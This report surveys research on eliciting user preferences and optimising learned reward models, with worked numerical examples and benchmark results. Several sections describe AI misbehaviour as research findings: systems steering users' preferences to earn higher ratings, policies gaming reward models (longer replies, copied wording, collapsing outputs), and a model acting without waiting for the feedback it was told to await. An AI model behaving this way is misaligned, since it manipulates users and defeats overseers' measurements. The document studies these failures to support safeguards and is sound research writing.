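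To do that, the system has to offer more than two answers and record them separately. "Equally good" is evidence about the weights. "I'm not sure yet" is a reason to come back later or supply more information. If someone answers "I can't compare these", the system should leave the weights unchanged and mark the pair as unresolved. People won't always use these labels precisely, so the system can check some of the answers by slightly improving one option and asking again.

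The system can also store a range of weights. If she considers any weight on caution from 0.3 to 0.6 reasonable, the system records one reply as better for her only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. The range is part of her view, so more questions needn't narrow it. They should narrow a posterior, because its spread represents what the system doesn't know.

### Whether asking changes what people want

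If people form preferences while answering, the interviewer may influence the result. The GATE experiment found no sign of a systematic shift in people's judgments, which is mildly reassuring about five-minute interviews with a model used only to learn their preferences. But the comparison group had also just thought about their preferences while writing a prompt, so the comparison would not reveal any change caused by that thinking.

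Language models can change people's minds when that is their task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the human experts had chosen their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

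Those systems were trying to persuade, so the results don't contradict GATE's. Their advantage seemed to come from producing more information quickly, and coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This is still relevant to elicitation because an interviewer that explains the options also supplies information. Telling a user that rice can cause food poisoning before asking whether she wants warnings may improve her answer, but the choice of facts can also steer it.

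A system could learn to steer people without anybody intending it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of a decision-making agent to cover this. The standard model has states, actions, the consequences of each action and one reward function. The paper replaces that single function with a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where θ represents what the person currently wants and can change in response to the agent's actions. The same event can then be good under one θ and bad under another.

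Suppose a user rates an assistant's careful replies 6 out of 10 and its short ones 3, but a series of leading questions would make her rate the short ones 8. A system that maximises the ratings she gives at the time would score higher by asking those questions and then giving short replies. She would end up with replies she originally rated 3 instead of 6. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward this kind of questionable influence, but the theory doesn't establish how often it happens.

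Choosing questions by expected information gain carries less of this risk, because the calculation treats the weights as fixed, so a question doesn't score higher for changing them. The risk is greater with a question-writing model trained by reinforcement learning. If its reward depends on predicting or pleasing the user afterwards, it can increase that reward by making her easier to predict or please. To test for this, researchers could randomly assign people to different interviewers or to none, record the same choices before and after, and repeat the measurement some weeks later.

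### Repairs and their price

Repeating questions is the most direct way to check whether answers are consistent. Disagreement within a session mostly reflects slips and wavering, while additional disagreement between sessions suggests that preferences have changed. However, six repeats take up nearly a third of a 20-question interview and can still miss inconsistency. Someone who answers 20% of repeats differently has a 26% chance of answering all six the same way as before. The system should also vary the order and layout, as the kidney studies did, so that people don't simply recall their earlier answers.

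Discounting old answers helps a system keep up when preferences change. Suppose it multiplies the weight of every earlier answer by 0.8 after each new one. In the example with odds of a million to one, it would favour caution after three contrary answers instead of eleven. But its evidence could never add up to more than five answers' worth, so its estimate would stay vaguer even for someone whose preferences never changed. Keswani and colleagues suggest this kind of discounting, as well as models that allow interactions between attributes, but warn that most such repairs require knowing in advance which problem to expect.

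Mixing random questions with active ones requires less advance knowledge. If four questions in 20 are random, some will cover cases the current model would never have selected. Keswani and colleagues tested the strategies separately, so the best proportion is unknown. The random answers are also a fair sample for checking predictions, as long as the system predicts each one before learning from it. Four answers are too few to measure accuracy well for one user, but 50 users give 200 answers, enough to estimate an accuracy of 85% to within about 2.5 percentage points (one standard error).

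The designer should compare that accuracy with how consistently people answer. If a person makes her usual choice 86% of the time on such pairs, a model that correctly predicts 85% of her choices can hardly be improved by using more of them. The check should also include some pairs for which rival rules predict different choices, since random pairs can't distinguish fixed weights from a threshold. A richer model could represent the threshold, but fitting it would take more answers.

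Finally, the system can show people the weights it has inferred and let them object. This could catch a wrong rule or a missing attribute that more choice data would not reveal. Bare numbers work poorly because people judge stated weights without much regard to the range of each attribute. It is easier to judge a concrete consequence, such as "You seem willing to read 100 extra words for a food safety warning. Is that right?" Even then, a person may agree because the description sounds plausible, or come to want what the system tells her she wants. A designer can measure the first problem by occasionally showing test participants a description inferred from someone else's answers. If they accept it as readily as their own, their approval is not evidence that the weights are right.

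## Acting safely on elicited preferences

A system can predict a user's choices well on test questions and still pick a reply she dislikes when it searches for the best one, because the test uses ordinary pairs of replies and the search looks for replies with extreme scores.

Suppose a learned score is exactly right for 99% of replies and far too high for the other 1%. Two replies drawn at random include an overrated one about 2% of the time, so the score ranks at least 98% of test pairs correctly. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 100 replies, there's a 63% chance that at least one of them is overrated, in which case the system picks an overrated reply. With 1,000 replies, this is almost certain. Choosing from more replies therefore makes the outcome worse, even though the score's test accuracy hasn't changed.

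### Attributes nobody asked about

A score can be too high because it leaves out an attribute the user cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such an omission does unlimited damage. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes and wants more of each. A robot maximizes an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can eventually increase one only by reducing another.

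Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can total at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and page space. The robot's objective is revenue plus engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, the other two attributes start at 6.78 each, and none can fall below zero.

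| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Robot's objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first because revenue and engagement were too low. It peaks when all four attributes are equal, then falls below its starting value once revenue and engagement pass 6.78. A trial that ended at the second row would not have revealed any problem with the objective.

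The loss in this example is limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It also requires, loosely, that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which is true if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical conditions hold. Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes true utility below any given level, whatever method the robot uses. This matters more for an agent that acts on the world for a long time than for an assistant choosing among finished replies, because a fixed set of replies limits how bad each attribute can get.

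One remedy is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. In the example, this prevents the harm but also any benefit, because revenue and engagement can only grow at the expense of the other two attributes. The robot would also need a list of the attributes to hold constant, which nobody has made.

Another remedy is to let the person revise the objective while the robot works. If the robot can waste resources, it might destroy a lot of diversity for very little revenue before she reacts, and the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only to benefit a listed one. The person lists the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the gain in utility per unit of resource, and changes the list as sensitivities change.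 In the example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.25 and the others with 0.07, so the original objective is a good starting point. When every attribute reaches 5, all four sensitivities are 0.1 and she should stop the robot.

In theory, combining the remedies works even better. If the robot trades only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one in each round, and holds the rest constant, it reaches the best possible state. But the person has to notice that diversity is falling and judge how much that matters, even though it isn't part of the objective. A user who sees one reply at a time may not notice that warnings have gradually disappeared.

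### Choices that fit more than one utility

Even with a complete list of attributes, the same choices can fit very different utilities. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of each answer depends on β times a difference in utility, so reversing the signs of β and every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The answers therefore cannot distinguish a user who usually picks what she likes from a user with opposite tastes who usually picks what she dislikes.

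*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It divides behaviour into a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A system that could predict everything she does therefore still couldn't rule out any reward function. Whatever the system did on her behalf, its regret would be at least half the largest possible under some reward function.

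Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones, such as one in which the planner ignores the reward function and just reproduces the person's behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to describe the person's biases. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the realistic explanation gives another of about the same length. These comparisons assume a "reasonable" programming language for writing the explanations, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a mistake, which it can't derive from observation alone.

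People share many such assumptions, so they can dismiss the user with reversed tastes, but ordinary cases are harder. In the Swedish health-care study, people chose the safer treatment far more often than their stated costs implied. This could reflect a real concern for safety or a habit of picking whatever is easiest to defend. A system has to decide which explanation is true if it acts for the person, but not if it only predicts their choices.

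Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for when ambiguity about the reward function matters. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. They apply this test to several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each and a correct model of how people produce it.

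Surprisingly, their results show that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the options, while someone who errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts also reveals how far apart they are, because she errs more often when the difference is small. The order alone isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a traveller prefers a direct flight to one with a stop, and either to being stranded. Utilities of 10, 6 and 0 fit this order, and so do 10, 4 and 0. If a booking assistant can get her either the flight with a stop for certain or an even chance of the direct flight or being stranded, it should choose the certain flight under the first set of utilities and the gamble under the second.

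Ambiguity that was harmless during learning can also become harmful when conditions change. Suppose 20% of cheap flights are late, and a system learns from the traveller's bookings that a cheap fare is worth 6 to her on average. An on-time flight could be worth 7 to her and a late one 2, or an on-time flight could be worth 5 and a late one 10. If half the flights start running late, the fare is worth 4.5 in the first case and 7.5 in the second. Asking her to compare an on-time flight with a late one would remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that for many kinds of data, including demonstrations, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

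| What the answers leave open | When it affects decisions |
|---|---|
| A constant added to every utility | Never, for choices between options under the same weights |
| The overall scale of the utilities | When a system compares people, or compares a benefit with the burden of a question |
| The size of the gaps between ranked options | When outcomes are uncertain |
| The separate weights of two attributes that always move together | When an option has one without the other |
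| How an action's value divides among its possible outcomes | When the chances of those outcomes change |
| Whether a pattern of choices is a preference or a bias | Whenever the system acts for the person |

Combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity if each resolves something the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the data sources they studied left similar ambiguities when all the data came from one environment, so collecting data under different conditions may help more than adding another kind of question.

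### Optimising a learned score

Early experiments measured what happens when a developer optimises an imperfect score harder and harder. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human judgment and trained other reward models, or *proxies*, on its labels. As a policy optimised a proxy, its reward under the fixed model rose, levelled off and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in direct preference optimisation and related methods. Both results fit the curve

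$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the model and of its dataset. With $a$ at 2 and $b$ at 1, the reward peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and is back where it started at about 55.

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that the gain in true reward can be at most

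$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across replies, $K$ is the divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all replies that could answer a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting point can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors. The logarithm grows slowly. With $p$ at 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

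To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to new prompts. The highest true reward reached grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95–99% of the variation. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, but for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The researchers haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences.

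The proof also treats the rewards of different replies as independent, so judging one reply gives no information about the others. In a model with a few weights, by contrast, every answer helps to predict the rewards of all the other replies. The formula therefore can't be used to work out how far a system can optimise after 20 answers from one user.

Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always make outputs worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output still ranks them perfectly. Errors do harm when they favour the outputs that optimisation finds. In one case it describes, changing a prompt raised the measured match between a system's explanations and the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system had learned to copy the wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

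A reward model's test accuracy doesn't show which kind of error its scores have. *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with similar accuracy on standard benchmarks to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on other tasks while the other collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their scores by writing longer replies, while reply lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

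Better tests of reward models may help. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its accuracy score is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several replies, but that a high score is necessary, not sufficient, for good results in reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by the harm it would do during training. This usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. For individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims to correlate much better with the resulting policy's quality than other benchmarks do. Developers can also collect new judgments and retrain the reward model as the policy changes, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the benefit shrinks with each round.

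### How much information safety would take

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent before it could safely maximise a fixed objective. The objective scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set no higher than what an agent with no information could achieve. An agent with no information is useless but harmless, because it isn't competent enough to do serious damage.

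Their lower limit on the information a designer must supply is the product of two numbers. One reflects how rare acceptable outcomes are. The other reflects how unlikely the agent is to be able to reach any particular outcome, which matters because the designer has to cover alternatives. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on their scale, pursuing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and even a capable agent could reach any given outcome only one time in a million. The designer then has to supply at least 2.3 million bits, while twenty answers to two-way questions supply at most 20 bits.

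The calculation assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with equal value, but still assume that the groups are independent of one another. If a weighted sum of three attributes captured everything the designer cared about, 20 good answers could be enough to rank every outcome fairly accurately. The disagreement is therefore about how much structure human preferences have, and whether that structure still holds for outcomes unlike any that people have judged.

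Marklund and colleagues also prove that, no matter how little information the designer supplies, some combination of objective and level of optimisation does better than acting without information, as long as the options available to an uninformed agent differ in value. A developer can limit optimisation by keeping the policy close to its starting point or by stopping training early, but both methods lose some of its benefit.

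### Choosing when the weights are uncertain

A system usually has to act before it knows a user's weights exactly. In the earlier example with four equally likely sets of weights, reply X has a utility of 7.8, 8.4, 4.2 or 4.8, while reply Y always has a utility of 6. Three standard rules disagree about which reply to send:

| Rule | Reply X | Reply Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | 6.3 | 6 | X |
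| Highest utility in the worst case | 4.2 | 6 | Y |
| Lowest maximum regret | 1.8 | 2.4 | X |

Choosing by expected utility depends on the probabilities being right. Here the third and fourth candidates, who prefer Y, have a combined probability of 50%. If that total rose above 58%, split evenly between them, Y would have the higher expected utility. The rule suits small decisions that a system makes many times, since gains and losses average out.

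The worst-case rule ignores probabilities and would choose Y even if X were bad for only one user in a million. That caution makes sense when a mistake is irreversible, but it can let the least plausible candidate determine the choice. The designer has to decide which candidates are plausible enough to include.

Because minimax regret compares each option with the best one available, adding an option that the system won't choose can change its decision. Suppose a third reply, Z, scores 0 for helpfulness, 12 for caution and 0 for brevity. Z has a utility of 7.2 under the third candidate, which raises X's maximum regret to 3.0, while Y's stays at 2.4. The system now sends Y instead of X. It doesn't send Z, because Z's maximum regret is 7.2.

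None of these rules protects against an attribute missing from the list, since every candidate uses the same list. Limiting optimisation gives some protection. One way to do this is to multiply the policy's ordinary probability of giving each reply by $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is the reply's expected utility and λ sets the strength of optimisation. If X and Y start out equally likely, the system sends X 57% of the time with λ at 1 and 95% of the time with λ at 10. Limiting optimisation achieves little with only two replies, but with many it makes the system less likely to choose one whose high score is an error. In the example where 1% of scores are far too high, a system that picks the highest-scoring of 10 replies chooses an overrated one about 10% of the time, compared with 63% when it picks from 100.

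The system can also ask the user a question if its value of information exceeds the burden of answering. In the earlier example, the most valuable question was a direct choice between X and Y. Asking it also gives her a chance to notice something the attribute list left out, as long as the difference is visible in the replies.

### Treating a stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a written objective as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind, rather than as a complete statement of their wishes. It assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that produce good behaviour in the environment they are designing for. The system then assigns a probability to each possible true reward function, based on how likely it is to have led a designer to write this objective for that environment.

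Suppose a designer writes an objective for an assistant that answers questions about films. The objective rewards brevity and doesn't mention links to shops, because none of the replies the designer looked at contained one. Taken literally, it gives links a weight of zero. Inverse reward design treats that weight as unknown, since any weight would have produced the same behaviour. Suppose it could equally well be −5, 0 or 5. In a new setting, the assistant can send a reply that scores 8 for brevity and contains a link, or one that scores 7 without a link. The first reply scores higher under the literal objective, but its true value could be 3, 8 or 13. A system guarding against the worst case therefore sends the second, which is worth 7 whatever the weight on links.

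This approach depends on cautious planning as well as the inference. In the example, the average value of the reply with the link is still 8, so a system maximising expected utility would send it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several cautious rules, such as maximising the worst-case reward or comparing each option with a familiar reference point. All of them may make the system avoid new things that the designer would have liked.

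*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) turns the method into a sequence of queries. The designer chooses between candidate reward functions, and the system picks the candidates whose comparison should reveal the most about the true reward. But the designer judges them by the behaviour they produce in the training environment, so if no reply there contains a link, these queries can't reveal the weight on links. The designer also needs to see a situation in which links occur. The system must also be able to detect links, because it has no basis for caution if its attributes don't distinguish a reply with a link from one without.

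### Asking, relaxing a requirement or acting

Language model agents face a simpler version of this decision whenever a request leaves something open. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases the agent's response on which actions would be acceptable under every preference that fits what the person has said. If an action is acceptable under all of them, the agent should take it. If each possible preference could be satisfied but no single action satisfies them all, the agent should ask. If the requirements rule out every action, learning more about preferences won't help, and the agent should propose the change to the requirements that gives up the least, among those the task permits.

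For example, a group choosing a flat may not have said whether it prefers a balcony or a garden. If the same flat is best either way, the agent doesn't need to ask. If no flat meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time, the agent should suggest relaxing one of them. Under this rule, an assistant choosing between replies X and Y should ask, because two of the four candidates prefer each reply. The rule doesn't consider how much an answer would improve the decision, so the assistant should ask even if X and Y were almost equally good for everyone.

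Li and colleagues (not the GATE team) built 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching pairs. The tasks come in pairs that look alike, but in one the model should act and in the other it should ask or relax a requirement. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. It got 14% of those tasks wrong, compared with under 1% of the tasks where it needed to ask or relax a requirement. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, also erred more often on tasks where it should have acted.

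A response could contain the right decision and still be unusable. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, Li and colleagues compared the original prompts with ones that spelled out what the response had to contain, and with ones that also asked for supporting evidence. The table gives the percentage of tasks with the right decision and the percentage with a fully correct response, which also had to get the action, question or change itself right.

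| Model | Decision, original | Decision, explicit | Decision, with evidence | Full response, original | Full response, explicit | Full response, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.6 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7 | 90.6 | 94.2 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 50.8 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

Much of the original gap came from the prompts. In the full set, Astra correctly decided to relax a requirement in all 720 tasks that called for it, but every response failed because it left out a field that the prompts hadn't described consistently. The decisions also improved, which suggests that asking a model to show which action works under each possible preference helps it recognise when a question is unnecessary.

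The benchmark has exact answers because each preference task hides just one comparison from a person's ranking. Real users leave out much more, and they may care about attributes that neither they nor the model has mentioned. A low rate of missed questions on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean a model will ask when it should in ordinary conversations.

### Whether preferences are the right target

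*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that a system should give people what they prefer. It argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, that some values can't be compared on a common scale, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

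The role of a pharmacist shows the appeal of this view. A customer may prefer short answers, but a good pharmacist still warns her about a dangerous combination of painkillers. Under professional standards, her preference isn't a reason to drop the warning. A large weight on caution would be a poor substitute for such a standard, as it was for the parent's threshold.

A defender of preferences can reply that negotiating the standards also requires asking people what they prefer. People must say which standards they favour and what they would give up for them, and their answers will be as noisy and as sensitive to wording as any others. They can also have preferences about rules, including rules that override their own momentary wishes. But it doesn't follow that a system should maximise preference satisfaction. People can use comparisons to help draft a standard and then treat it as binding,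 without weighing it against convenience each time.

Another reply is that standards leave many choices open. No professional standard determines how long a film recommendation should be, and a user's weights are a sensible way to decide. Accepting the objection would therefore restrict the methods in this report without making them useless. The system would use elicited weights to choose among actions that the standards permit, much as the ε-constraint method maximises one attribute while requiring a minimum on another. When options are incomparable, it could let the user choose instead of calculating an answer.

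### What would justify relying on the system

A system may also fail to act on preferences it has been given. In another test by Li and colleagues, models had to ask a question or propose a change and then wait for feedback before acting. When Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it was often because it supplied an action without waiting. Asking users more about their preferences would not fix this, because the model already had the relevant instruction and didn't follow it.

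For low-stakes uses, such as adjusting the style of replies, a few tests are enough. The learned weights should predict a user's choices on random pairs about as well as her own consistency allows. In a blind comparison, users should prefer replies personalised for them to those personalised for somebody else. This comparison must use the same amount of optimisation as the finished product. If the product picks the best of 16 replies, users should judge replies picked that way rather than random ones. Users should also be able to see and change what the system has inferred, since mistakes do little harm if users can easily correct them.

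High-stakes uses, such as recommending medical treatment or moving money, need further tests:

- Increase the optimisation step by step, past the level planned for use, and have people judge the results at each step. They should look at the whole outcome, because a measured score can rise while something else fails, as in the training run whose win rate climbed while its replies shrank to nothing.
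- Recalculate the decision with every plausible set of weights and model of human error, and with answers to different forms of question on different days. If the recommendation changes, the system should leave the decision to a person.
- Test it where conditions differ from those in the interview, especially where attributes that used to move together come apart.
- Pay people to find options that score highly but that they would reject.
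- Measure separately how often the system acts when it should have asked, and how often it exceeds its permissions.

Better elicitation doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to show that a system's serious mistakes are very rare. If a system makes no serious mistake in 300 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a serious mistake, and the trials have to resemble the situations the system will face. Few developers could have people judge that many outcomes carefully. Where even a very rare mistake is unacceptable, developers therefore need safeguards that work even if the learned preferences are wrong, such as limits on what the system can do by itself, human approval for irreversible actions and a reliable way to stop it.
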